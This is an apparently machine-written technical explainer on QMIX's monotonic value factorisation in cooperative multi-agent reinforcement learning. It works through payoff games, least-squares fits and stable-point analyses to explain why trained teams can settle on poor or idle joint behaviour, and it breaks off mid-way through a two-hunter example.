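# Degenerate solutions in QMIX: monotonic value factorisation, misleading fairness scores and the regularisers tried

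## How QMIX builds a team value from individual values

QMIX trains a team of agents that share one reward, such as robots in a warehouse or units on the same side of a battle game. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. It is now a common baseline in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn together by trial and error. Each agent learns a score for each of its actions, and a neural network combines the agents' scores into one team value, which may never fall when an agent's score rises. This rule lets each agent choose actions using only its own scores, but it also restricts what the team can learn. Training can end in poor joint behaviour, in the extreme case with every agent idle. A fairness index may then rate the team as almost perfectly equal because all the agents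 achieve equally little.

### A team with one reward

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets it out in full. At each step the environment is in some state s. Each agent i receives a partial observation and picks an action u_i, and these actions together form the joint action u. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the whole team a single reward r. The team aims for a high return, the sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Since no agent sees the state, each one acts on its history τ_i of past observations and actions.

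In the 2018 StarCraft experiments, each unit could see only within a fixed radius and could not tell a dead ally from one outside that radius. The team received reward for damage dealt, with bonuses for each kill and for winning, scaled so that the total for an episode was at most 20. The reward did not show which unit had earned it.

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read the full state and every agent's history. Once deployed, an agent has only its own history. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution.

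QMIX builds on Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the return that follows action u in state s, provided it acts as well as it can afterwards. When it takes an action, receives r and lands in s′, it forms a target

y = r + γ max_u′ Q(s′, u′)

and adjusts its estimate to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s, u). That difference is the temporal-difference error. Deep Q-networks compute Q with a neural network and add two devices for stability. A replay buffer stores past experience, from which training draws random batches, and a target network, an older copy of the learner, supplies the Q inside the target. Under partial observability a recurrent network takes the place of the plain one and carries a running summary of the history.

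The maximum in the target is hard to compute for a team. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by ten. An agent with only its own observations could not use even a perfect table of joint values to choose its action. If every agent instead runs Q-learning separately on the team reward, each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. In the 2018 battles, independent learners never won consistently on any map.

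Full centralisation can also fail. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained a single central learner on two-player grid games and found that it often kept one player active and left the other "lazy". Once the first player had a useful policy, the second player's exploration mostly interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so training discouraged the second player from acting.

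### Individual-Global-Max and the plain sum

A middle course learns one team value, Q_tot, but computes it from individual values Q_i that each depend only on agent i's own history and action. For this to help, the agents' separate choices must agree with the team's best choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the requirement its name, Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

argmax_u Q_tot(τ, u) = ( argmax_u1 Q_1(τ_1, u_1), …, argmax_un Q_n(τ_n, u_n) )

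If each agent takes its own highest-valued action, the resulting greedy joint action also has the highest team value. Five agents with ten actions each therefore need to compare only 50 values instead of 100,000. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this reduces the search from exponential to linear in the number of agents. The search is needed both to choose actions and to compute the maximum in every training target.

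IGM concerns only the learned team value, Q_tot. If Q_tot is a poor estimate of the true return, the agents' greedy actions can satisfy IGM and still form a poor joint action.

The simplest way to satisfy IGM is to add. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, set

Q_tot(τ, u) = Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n).

Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's action, so maximising every term maximises the sum. Training compares the sum with the team reward and passes the error back through the addition into each agent's network. No agent receives its own reward. Even so, in one of the grid games, where players fetch objects and carry them home, the learned values separated the two players' contributions, with a player's own value rising just before it dropped off an object.

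However, the individual values only rank an agent's actions and have no meaning as forecasts of return, so Baisero and colleagues prefer to call them utilities.

### The monotonic mixing network

QMIX replaces the sum with a wider family of functions. It requires only that the team value never fall when an individual value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This monotonicity constraint is enough for the agents' greedy choices to maximise the team value. Starting from any joint action, switching agent 1 to its own highest-valued action raises Q_1 or leaves it unchanged, so Q_tot cannot fall. The same holds as agents 2 to n switch in turn. These switches end at the greedy joint action without ever lowering the team value, so no joint action can have a higher one.

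There is a small gap between this result and the equation for IGM, because the constraint allows a slope of zero. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q_tot may then have more maxima than the individual values do. If the slope for one agent is zero throughout some state, changing that agent's action there does not change the team value.

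QMIX computes the team value in four steps.

1. Each agent's network reads the current observation and the agent's last action. A recurrent layer (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, with 64 dimensions) updates its summary of the history, and the output layer gives one value for each action. The agents share a single set of weights, and an identity code in the input lets them behave differently.
2. The value of the action that each agent actually took goes into the mixing network, which therefore receives n numbers.
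3. Separate networks read the global state and output the weights and biases of the mixing network. Networks that generate another network's parameters in this way bear the name hypernetworks. QMIX takes the absolute value of the generated weights and leaves the biases free to be negative.
4. The mixing network passes the n values through one hidden layer of 32 units and adds up the results.

Written out, with W and v for the generated weights and b and c for the generated biases, the mixing network is

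z_k = Σ_i |W_ki(s)| Q_i + b_k(s)

Q_tot = Σ_k |v_k(s)| ELU(z_k) + c(s).

ELU, the exponential linear unit, returns z when z is positive and e^z − 1 otherwise. Its slope is 1 on the positive side and e^z on the negative side, and so is always above zero. The chain rule then gives

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = Σ_k |v_k(s)| · ELU′(z_k) · |W_ki(s)| ≥ 0,

because no factor in any term is negative. The biases drop out on differentiation, which is why QMIX can leave their sign free.

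QMIX feeds the state into the hypernetworks because, if the state were an ordinary input to a network with non-negative weights, increasing a state input could never lower the team value. Through the hypernetworks, the team value can depend on the state in any way while remaining monotonic in the individual values for each state. QMIX also uses ELU instead of the more common ReLU. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the extended version of the original paper, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain that with non-negative weights a negative input tends to stay negative. ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input, would then cut off the learning signal to every agent.

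### Payoffs that fit and payoffs that do not

We can see how much QMIX gains over a sum even in games where two agents each choose A or B once and the team receives a payoff. The table below gives two such games that Rashid and colleagues use, with the fits that minimise squared error when all four joint actions count equally.

| Joint action | Game 1 payoff | Best sum | Best monotonic fit | Game 2 payoff | Best sum | Best monotonic fit |
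|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

In a sum, an agent's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever the other agent does. In game 1 the switch adds 1 if the other agent plays A and 7 if it plays B, so no sum fits. A monotonic function has no trouble. Let each agent give A the value 0 and B the value 1, and take

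Q_tot = 1 + ELU(7Q_1 + 7Q_2 − 7).

This is a QMIX mixing network with a single hidden unit, and it returns 0.001, 1, 1 and 8.

Game 2 changes one number, and neither method can fit the new payoffs. An agent does better with A if the other agent plays A (2 against 1), and with B if the other plays B (8 against 1). But its individual values must rank A and B the same way whatever its teammate does at that step. If B ranks higher, monotonicity requires the payoff for (B, A) to be at least that for (A, A), which would mean 1 ≥ 2. If A ranks higher, the payoff for (A, B) must be at least that for (B, B), which would mean 1 ≥ 8. The same problem arises in any task where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step.

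QMIX can still choose the best joint action when it cannot represent a game's payoffs exactly. In game 2, the best monotonic fit blurs the three lower payoffs together but still ranks (B, B) first. In other games, the fit no longer ranks the best joint action first.

Poor value estimates can also lead to a bad choice one step earlier. In a two-step game by the same authors, agent 1 first chooses between a game that always gives a reward of 7 and one that can give 8. VDN learned a value of about 6.5 for the best outcome of the second game, so it chose the certain 7. QMIX learned a value of 8.00 for that outcome and received the reward of 8. Both methods had trained on purely random actions, so exploration cannot explain the difference.

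Rashid and colleagues state that a wide enough mixing network can approximate any monotonic function. This overstates what the ELU network above can represent. The slope of ELU never decreases as its input grows, and the mixing weights are non-negative, so a rise in one agent's value adds at least as much to the team value when a teammate's value is high as when it is low. Payoffs of 0 if neither agent does the job, 7 if either does it alone and 8 if both do it are monotonic but break this condition. On such a game the mixing network can do no better than VDN's sum. This limit follows from the formula and would not apply to a tanh layer, which Rashid and colleagues also tried in StarCraft, with at most small gains in learning speed.

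Partial observability adds another restriction. Two states may look identical to an agent but require opposite rankings of its actions. The agent will rank its actions the same way in both, and no mixing network can correct the ranking in the state where it is wrong.

### Loss, replay and exploration

QMIX trains the agent networks and the hypernetworks together, on one loss. For a batch of stored steps it minimises

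L = Σ (y − Q_tot(τ, u, s))², with y = r + γ max_u′ Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′),

where the older target network supplies the Q_tot inside y. To find the maximum, each agent picks its own highest-valued action for the next step, and the target mixing network combines those n values.

The error y − Q_tot is a single number for the whole team. It reaches agent i multiplied by the slope ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, so the mixing network determines how much credit or blame each agent receives. Since no slope is negative, the error pushes every agent's value in the same direction. If the team does worse than estimated, the update lowers the value of the action each agent took, even if that agent did its part well. The exception is an agent whose slope is zero, which learns nothing from that step.

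In the 2018 experiments, the agents played an episode, stored it in a buffer of the latest 5,000 episodes, and trained on random batches of 32. The weights were copied to the target network every 200 episodes. The agents explored with epsilon-greedy action selection, each taking its highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. The rate ε fell from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed there. After training, the agents act on their individual values alone, without the mixing network.

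Each agent randomises independently of the others, which matters for what the buffer contains. Tao and colleagues write out the resulting distribution. With n agents and |U| actions each, a joint action that matches the greedy one for m of the agents has probability

(ε/|U|)^(n−m) · (1 − ε + ε/|U|)^m.

With five agents, ten actions each and ε = 0.05, all five agents act greedily on about 79 per cent of steps. A joint action in which two particular agents each take a specific non-greedy action while the other three act greedily occurs about once in 46,000 steps. The squared loss is averaged over samples from the buffer, so such a joint action has almost no influence on the fit.

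### The 2018 ablations

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues tested three ablations of QMIX, which are versions reduced to show what the missing component contributes. QMIX-NS had no hypernetworks, so its mixing weights were the same in every state. QMIX-Lin had no hidden layer and took a sum with weights that depended on the state. VDN-S took an unweighted sum and added a term computed from the state.

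On a map with three identical Marines, nonlinear mixing was unnecessary. On two maps that combined Stalkers (ranged units) with Zealots (melee units), good performance required both the state and nonlinear mixing, and QMIX-NS did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

The 2020 version revised part of this account. Its authors plotted QMIX's learned mixing functions in StarCraft and found them close to linear at most time steps. A variant with two linear layers and no nonlinearity between them recovered most of QMIX's advantage. Two stacked linear layers can represent no more than one, but gradient descent trains them faster, so the authors attributed most of the advantage to easier optimisation. The ablations compare only win rates, so they don't show whether the state input or the nonlinearity affects how likely a team is to fall idle.

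### What counts as a degenerate solution

A degenerate solution is a trivial joint behaviour, such as all agents idling, that the team converges to even though it could earn a far higher return. Several other problems can look similar in a training log.

A merely suboptimal policy is not degenerate. In the two-step game, VDN chooses a reward of 7 over 8, but its agents still act sensibly and collect most of the available reward. The lazy agent described by Sunehag and colleagues is closer to degenerate, since one player has stopped contributing while the other still scores. Whether such a case qualifies depends on how much return the team loses, and there is no agreed threshold. Anyone who applies the term needs to name a reference, such as the return of the best known policy on the same task.

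A very low score is not sufficient evidence either. In the 2020 StarCraft tests, QMIX's median win rate was 3 per cent on one of the hardest scenarios and 1 per cent on another, and its authors suspected that exploration was the bottleneck. Units that fight hard and lose have the same win rate as units that stand still, so telling them apart requires counting their actions or watching the replays.

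Diverging value estimates are errors in the learned values, and they may or may not harm the agents' behaviour. In the 2018 battles no return could exceed 20, so a team value of 200 would show that the estimates had diverged. The agents might still play well, because each agent's choices depend only on how it ranks its own actions. An idle team can still have accurate values. If idling earns no reward and Q_tot predicts a return of zero, the loss is close to zero and does not reveal the problem.

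Unfinished training is the hardest case to exclude. Tao and colleagues separate a transient phase, in which the greedy joint action keeps changing, from a steady phase, in which it stays the same. To test a greedy joint action, they minimise the loss under the data distribution and any loss weights that follow from that action, then check whether the result has the same greedy joint action. If it does, they call the action a stable point, and one task may have several. For QMIX, the test assumes that the mixing network always reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training does not guarantee. In practice, the evidence for a stable point is a greedy policy that, when evaluated with exploration switched off, stays the same over a long stretch of further training.

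It is hard to know in advance how long that stretch has to be. In the 2018 battles, both VDN and the independent learners quickly learned to attack the first visible enemy, then got rapidly worse as exploration led them to move around instead of firing. VDN recovered once it had learned to combine small movements with firing, but the independent learners never did. A VDN run stopped at its lowest point would have looked like a collapse.

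## Why a monotonic fit can rank the wrong joint action first

In a task with many steps, it is hard to tell a limitation of QMIX from unfinished training. A single-step game avoids much of this difficulty because there are no later rewards to estimate, so the training target is just the payoff. If the sampling of joint actions also stays fixed, learning amounts to fitting QMIX's table of joint-action values to the payoff table.

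### Learning as a least-squares fit

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, analyse an idealised QMIX in this way. Of all the tables that a monotonic function of individual values can produce, it picks one that minimises

Σ_u w(u) · (payoff(u) − Q_tot(u))²,

where the weight w(u) is 1 for every joint action u. In real training, the weight of a joint action is its share of the replay buffer. The idealised version sees every joint action equally often, finds the exact minimum and may use any monotonic function. If it still chooses badly, neither exploration, computing power nor the design of the mixing network can be to blame.

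More than one monotonic fit can minimise the fitting error. Suppose two agents, each with two actions, receive 1 if their actions match and 0 if they differ. One best fit assigns 1 to the first matching pair and 1/3 to the other three joint actions. Another assigns 1 to the second matching pair and 1/3 to the rest.

Rashid and colleagues also prove that when the fitted table has a single highest entry, that entry equals the true payoff. The idealised team therefore receives what it predicts for its greedy joint action, even when a better one exists. The errors are in joint actions the team avoids, so comparing predicted with actual returns would not reveal them.

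For VDN, the problem is linear, and *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the solution in closed form. The paper interprets an agent's credit as the difference between the outcome of its action and the outcome of the default behaviour in the data. For two agents and uniform sampling, the fitted value of a joint action is the average payoff of agent 1's action plus the average payoff of agent 2's action, minus the average payoff over the whole table.

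### A game with a risky best action

Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. They receive a reward of 8 if both choose A, a penalty of p if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best joint action is (A, A). Son and colleagues introduced the version with p = 12 in their work on QTRAN.

VDN ranks actions by their average payoff. If the other agent chooses at random, A averages (8 − 2p)/3, while B and C each average −p/3, so A ranks below them whenever p is greater than 8. The agent then prefers an action that is safe with most partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action, which researchers call relative overgeneralisation.

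A monotonic fit has more freedom, but it must still rank each agent's actions in one fixed order. Where that order contradicts the payoffs, the least-squares solution gives the conflicting entries a common average. Averaging m entries of size x with n entries of size y costs

mn/(m + n) · (x − y)²

in squared error. Two orders matter here.

- **A first for both agents.** Each joint action with a single A must then have at least the value of the corresponding joint actions without A. The four payoffs of −p conflict with the four payoffs of 0, and all eight entries become −p/2. The cost is 2p². The entry for (A, A) stays at 8.
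- **A last for both agents.** The entry for (A, A) must then be no higher than the four entries with a single A. These five entries take the average (8 − 4p)/5, at a cost of 0.8(8 + p)². The four zeros stay exact.

The agents could also rank A differently from each other, or both put it in the middle. At p = 12 these orders have losses between 315 and 397, and none gives the lowest loss at any value of p. The next table shows the fits for p = 12.

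| Agents choosing A | Joint actions | Payoff | Best sum | Best fit with A first | Best fit with A last | QMIX as trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 8 | −6.22 | 8 | −8 | −8.08 |
| One | 4 | −12 | −4.89 | −6 | −8 | −8.08 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | −3.56 | −6 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Total squared error | | | 455 | 288 | 320 | 320 |

When the penalty p for miscoordinating is 12, a fit that sums per-agent values ranks (A, A) below every other joint action and leads the agents to a payoff of 0. The best monotonic fit still ranks (A, A) first, because the squared error is 288 with A first and 320 with A last. At p = 16, ranking A last gives the smaller error, 460.8 against 512. The two errors are equal at p ≈ 13.8, about 1.7 times the reward for coordinating. Above that penalty, even a perfectly trained monotonic fit makes the agents avoid A.

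This corrects an example in *Weighted QMIX*, where Rashid and colleagues use the game with p = 12 to show that QMIX's best fit can choose the wrong joint action. The table they print has −12 in all five entries that involve A. Its total squared error is 400, which is higher than the best fit's. Their general claim is still true, because the best fit does choose the wrong joint action when p = 16.

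### Why trained networks can miss the best fit

Son and colleagues trained QMIX on the game with p = 12 for 20,000 steps with purely random actions. The result, in the last column of the table, is almost exactly the fit with A last. The mixing network can approximate both fits as closely as we like, so its capacity doesn't explain why training ended at the worse one.

One possible explanation is that gradient descent has reached a local minimum. Once both agents value A below B and C, a small change to the weights cannot alter that ranking, and no table with that ranking has a loss below 320. To reach the better fit, gradient descent would have to raise A's value above those of B and C, and the loss would increase along the way.

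The first updates also favour the wrong actions. If all joint actions start with about the same team value and the mixing slopes are similar, each update moves an individual value towards the average payoff of its action. At p = 12 that average is −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C, so A's value drops below the other two. Early training thus behaves like VDN, which stops ranking A first at p = 8, although the ideal monotonic fit ranks A first up to p = 13.8. For penalties between these two values, training can miss an optimum that the ideal fit would rank first. Son and colleagues report only the final values, so this account of early training is inferred from the formulas.

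Son and colleagues' follow-up work, *QTRAN++*, tests QMIX on a game with two equally likely states that have different best joint actions. QMIX tended to set the mixing weights to zero in one of the states, and its initial values determined which one.

*QR-MIX* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) raised the reward for coordinating to 12 and kept the penalty at 12. With uniform sampling, the fit that ranks A first would have a much lower total squared error than the fit that ranks it last, 288 against 461. QMIX still learned to avoid A, but its agents explored with ε = 0.2 instead of sampling uniformly. Once both agents avoid A, they choose (A, A) on only about 0.4 per cent of steps. When errors are weighted by how often each joint action is chosen, ranking A last gives the better fit, with an average squared error of 2.5 against 15.7. The experiment therefore does not show whether QMIX avoided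 A because training failed or because of the data, which changes as the agents learn.

Larger games show a similar pattern. Tao and colleagues generated random one-step games in which only a few joint actions gave a positive reward and a deviation by a single agent caused a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions had positive rewards, and QMIX usually found the one with the smallest. With five agents, it rarely found any joint action with a positive reward.

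### A theorem about uniform sampling

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, turned this kind of example into a theorem before proposing an exploration method of their own. Their game has n agents with k ≥ 3 actions each, numbered from 0 to k − 1. The payoff is

- R + δ if every agent chooses action 0,
- 0 if the numbers of the chosen actions add up to between 1 and k − 2,
- R in all other cases.

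Here R and δ are positive. The theorem assumes that training visits all joint actions equally often and reaches the best monotonic fit. QMIX then learns a policy that earns R instead of R + δ, however long it trains, for every δ up to

R · ( √( a(b + 1)/(a + b) ) − 1 ),

where b is the number of joint actions that pay 0 and a is the number that pay R.

For two agents with actions A, B and C, the payoffs are:

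| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | R + δ | 0 | R |
| **B** | 0 | R | R |
| **C** | R | R | R |

Action C always yields R, while A yields either more than R or nothing. With b = 2 and a = 6, the bound on δ is 0.5R. At that bound, QMIX would lose a third of the available payoff.

The proof compares the squared errors of two fits. If the table ranks (A, A) first, it has to fit the two zeros and the payoffs of R with their average, which gives an error of R²ab/(a + b). If it ranks (A, A) last, it fits that entry and the zeros with their average, which gives an error of b(R + δ)²/(b + 1). The second error is lower for small δ, and setting the two errors equal gives the bound.

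The proof's assumption that no other shape of table needs checking is not quite right. With R = 10 and δ = 0.4, the proof's fit with A last has a loss of 72.1, but a table that ranks C first, A second and B third has a loss of only 66.8. A table that puts A first can also achieve a loss of 120, rather than the proof's 150. For two agents and three actions, the conclusion still holds because the agents still choose C, and a table that leads to the wrong choice remains the best fit until δ reaches about 0.84R. The general formula relies on the same assumption, so its exact bound is less certain for larger teams.

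Mahajan and colleagues also trained QMIX on this game with R = 10 and δ = 0.4. It chose (C, C) and valued it at 11.87, although the true payoff is 10. The trained table is almost exactly a sum of per-agent values, since switching either agent from A to C adds about 2.9 regardless of what the other does. Its loss is 115.6, close to the 114.7 of the best plain sum. This is consistent with the limit of the ELU mixing network described earlier. In the table with a loss of 66.8, C helps an agent most when its partner plays B, the partner's lowest-valued action, and an ELU network cannot represent that pattern.

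The team loses little here, since the agents receive 10 instead of 10.4. The theorem shows that QMIX can be suboptimal under ideal conditions, but it doesn't show a collapse to a trivial policy. C is a sensible choice for an agent that can't rely on its partner.

### When one repair is enough

In maintenance planning, redundancy likewise makes an agent's best action depend on its partner's choice. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a two-agent game. Each agent looks after one component. Both components have failed, and each agent either repairs its own or does nothing. Repairs cost c₁ and c₂, and a system failure costs c_f, which is much larger. A series system works only if both components work. A parallel system needs only one working component, so only the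 cheaper repair is worth making.

In both systems, VDN's fitted value for agent i is c_f/2 − c_i higher for repairing than for doing nothing. Both agents therefore repair, which is right in the series system but wasteful in the parallel one.

According to the study's proposition, QMIX's monotonic factorisation "cannot represent the optimal joint action" in the parallel system. We can test this with a failure cost of 10 and repair costs of 1 and 2.

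| Who repairs | Parallel payoff | Best monotonic fit | Best fit with the optimum alone in first place | Series payoff | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −10 | −6 | −10 | −11 |
| Agent 1 only | −1 | −2 | −1 | −11 | −11 |
| Agent 2 only | −2 | −2 | −6 | −12 | −11 |
| Both | −3 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Total squared error | | 2 | 32 | | 2 |

The claim is too strong as worded. If agent 1 prefers to repair and agent 2 prefers to do nothing, a monotonic table can rank the best joint action first, with no ties, although it fits the other payoffs badly, with a loss of 32. The proof correctly concludes only that a monotonic function cannot reproduce the parallel system's payoffs exactly.

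The fit with the lowest loss gives the same team value, −2, to every joint action that includes a repair, so the best joint action ties with (Repair, Repair). When one agent does nothing, the other's repair raises the team value from −10 to −2, so each agent's individual value must be higher for repairing than for doing nothing. Both agents therefore repair, and the team receives a reward of −3 instead of −1.

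An ELU mixing network cannot produce this tie and again can do no better than VDN's sum, which has a loss of 25 here. That is still less than 32, so the network would also lead both agents to repair. It would give the result a value of −0.5, well above the true −3.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. The best monotonic fit has a loss of 2 in both systems, but it leads to the wrong action only in the parallel system. There, an agent works when it could have rested, which is the opposite of idleness.

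### What the networks learned in the Climb Game

Bhustali and colleagues also trained nine algorithms on the Climb Game, a standard coordination test with two agents and three actions each. The best joint action earns a reward of 11, but if one agent departs from it, the penalty can be 30. Each episode repeats the game 25 times, so the highest possible return is 275. The table shows the payoffs, the values learned in the best of 30 runs for VDN and for QMIX, and the monotonic fit with the lowest loss under uniform sampling.

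| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoff | VDN | QMIX | Lowest-loss monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 11 | −8.95 | 11.10 | 4.25 |
| 1, 2 | −30 | −4.51 | −9.54 | −17.67 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | −4.95 | 1.73 | 4.25 |
| 2, 1 | −30 | −12.11 | −9.54 | −17.67 |
| 2, 2 | 7 | −7.67 | −9.54 | −17.67 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | −8.11 | −9.54 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 4.25 |
| 3, 2 | 6 | 5.99 | −9.54 | 4.25 |
| 3, 3 | 5 | 5.55 | 1.59 | 5 |

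VDN's best run chose the joint action (3, 2), for a payoff of 6 and a return of 150. Its value estimate was almost exact for that joint action but far off for most of the others, including the best one, (1, 1), which it estimated at −8.95.

QMIX's best run found the optimum, but few of the others did. In that run, the two agents' individual values for action 2 were −5,154 and −5,412. ELU is almost flat for large negative inputs, so every joint action that includes action 2 received the same team value of −9.54, even (2, 2), which pays 7.

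Bhustali and colleagues describe QMIX's rare successes as coincidental, and the least-squares calculation supports this reading because the run that solved the game settled on a worse fit than one that fails. That run, QMIX's best, ranked action 1 first, then 3, then 2. With uniform sampling, the best fit for that order has the values 11, 1.67 and −9.4, close to what the network learned, and a total squared error of 1,460. The fit in the last column of the table has a lower error, 997, but leads both agents to action 3, for a payoff of 5.

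Two algorithms that learned a single policy for both agents always found the payoff of 11, so the game is easy when one learner chooses both actions.

### Redundancy in a system with four components

The study's main experiments last many steps. Each system has four components that wear out, and it works as long as at least k of them still work. It is a series system when k = 4 and a parallel system when k = 1. Each component has its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect or repair. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, and inspections cost between 3 and 8. The team's cost at each step also includes 750 times the probability that the system has failed, plus 4 if any agent inspects or repairs. Each agent sees only the estimated condition of its own component.

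With just four components, the planning algorithm SARSOP can compute a nearly optimal policy that uses information about all of them. Bhustali and colleagues ran each learning algorithm ten times and estimated costs from 100,000 simulations. The table gives the best result for each method. The actor–critic column covers four methods that train each agent's action probabilities directly and have no mixing network.

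| Components needed (k) | SARSOP | QMIX | QMIX's extra cost | VDN | Best decentralised actor–critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 50.41 | 56.71 | 12.5% | 58.18 | 53.58 |
| 2 | 138.59 | 144.31 | 4.1% | 148.93 | 145.99 |
| 3 | 303.93 | 309.16 | 1.7% | 309.25 | 310.36 |
| 4 (series) | 747.54 | 747.53 | 0.0% | 746.64 | 748.22 |

QMIX matches the planner in the series system, and its extra cost grows as the system gains redundancy, as we would expect from the repair game. The comparison with actor–critic methods fits this pattern, since QMIX does better than all four in every system except the parallel one.

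Monotonic mixing cannot explain the whole gap of 12.5 per cent. The four actor–critic methods do not have this constraint, yet their best runs in the parallel system cost between 6.3 and 14.9 per cent more than the planner's policy. Some of the extra cost probably comes from features that all the decentralised methods share, such as each agent seeing only its own component.

It is also unclear whether QMIX makes the mistake that the repair game predicts. In a breakdown of the extra costs, no single item explained them across algorithms and systems. Some policies repaired too much, others timed their inspections badly, and others allowed a higher risk of failure.

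None of the reported QMIX results in the parallel system looks like a collapse. The ten runs had costs between 56.71 and 64.08, all below the 70.19 of the best simple maintenance rule. Two runs of independent actor–critic, in which each agent learns entirely on its own, had costs of about 222. But the study scores each run by the best of its 11 checkpoints, so a QMIX team that learned a good policy and later stopped maintaining the system would still appear with its earlier, better score.

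## How training settles on inaction

On fixed data, QMIX fits a single table of payoffs, but in ordinary training the agents generate the data themselves. They mostly repeat their current greedy joint action, so its results fill the replay buffer. The next fit is then most accurate for the joint actions that appear most often in the buffer. A team that has stopped attempting a joint task collects almost no new evidence about it, so later training gives the agents little reason to try again.

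### The loop between behaviour and data

Rashid and colleagues point out in their work on Weighted QMIX that QMIX's loss weights each joint action by its share of the replay buffer, so the exploration strategy determines which errors add little to the loss.

For VDN, the averaging formula for uniform sampling has a more general form. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive it for two agents that explore with epsilon-greedy action selection. The fitted value of the joint action (i, j) is

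Q_tot(i, j) = E[payoff | agent 1 plays i] + E[payoff | agent 2 plays j] − E[payoff],

where each average uses the partner's actual mix of greedy and random actions. When ε is small, the first average depends almost entirely on how well action i works with the partner's current greedy action. If that greedy action changes, the fitted values change throughout the table, even though the payoffs are the same.

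Wan and colleagues draw the result as a transition diagram, in which each fitted table leads to the next. Training can end at a table that leads back to the same greedy joint action. When they trained VDN repeatedly on a one-step game with ε = 0.4, about 35 per cent of runs ended at the best joint action and about 65 per cent at a worse one. The game and exploration rate were the same in every run, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

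They also claim that monotonic mixing gives the same formula. The formula cannot hold for the best monotonic fit, because that fit differs from the best sum in several of the games above. It may still describe a trained QMIX network fairly well if the network has stayed close to a sum.

Tao and colleagues extend the idea to other methods by treating the greedy joint action as the state of a dynamical system,

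x_(k+1) = g(x_k),

where g stands for one complete round of fitting. The current greedy joint action x_k sets those parts of the loss that gradient descent does not adjust. In plain QMIX, this means the exploration distribution. Other methods also have loss weights that depend on x_k. Because the greedy joint action changes in jumps, the gradient of the loss jumps with it, and an analysis that assumes smooth learning can miss where training ends up.

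### Stable points

The test for a stable point, outlined earlier, applies to one history and one table of true joint-action values at a time. The full test has four steps.

1. Choose a candidate joint action, and set the exploration distribution and any loss weights as if the agents were already choosing it greedily.
2. Minimise the loss, and find the greedy joint action of every solution that reaches the minimum.
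3. If at least one of these solutions has the candidate as its greedy joint action, the candidate is a stable point.
4. If all of them do, it is strongly stable. Otherwise it is weakly stable.

Training can abandon a weakly stable joint action even after finding it, because another fit with the same loss favours a different one. An example is the earlier matching game, which pays 1 if two agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. When ε = 1, all joint actions are equally common and several fits tie for the lowest loss, so each matching pair is only weakly stable. At any lower ε, the current matching pair is more common in the data than the alternatives, so the best fit still ranks it highest. Both matching pairs are then strongly stable.

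Step 2 assumes that QMIX always reaches the lowest possible loss. Tao and colleagues call this the "ideal QMIX" and adopt it because the slopes of a real mixing network change during training in ways that are hard to predict. The assumption rules out local minima, but the results with a risky best action suggest that they are common in practice.

Tao and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, a joint action with the lowest payoff in the table is never a stable point of the ideal QMIX, unless all payoffs are equal. The proof assumes centralised exploration, in which the whole team either acts greedily or draws one random joint action. Under these conditions, idling can be stable only if some other joint action has a lower payoff, such as a failed attempt that incurs a penalty.

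The theory also simplifies real training in two ways. It takes the true joint-action values as given, but in a long task they include later rewards, which depend on what the agents do next. It also assumes that the data change as soon as the greedy joint action changes, but a replay buffer holds old episodes for some time.

### A hunt with two agents

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, explain relative overgeneralisation with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous prey. Attacking together succeeds, attacking alone leads to injury, and each hunter's partner acts randomly at first. Suppose that a joint capture pays the team 10, a lone attempt costs p, and anything else pays 0. If the partner attempts the capture with probability q, an agent's average payoffs are

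- 10q − p(1 − q) for attempting the capture,
- −pq for holding back.

Holding back doesn't average zero because the whole team pays when the partner attacks alone. Attempting the capture is better on average only if

q > p/(10 + 2p).

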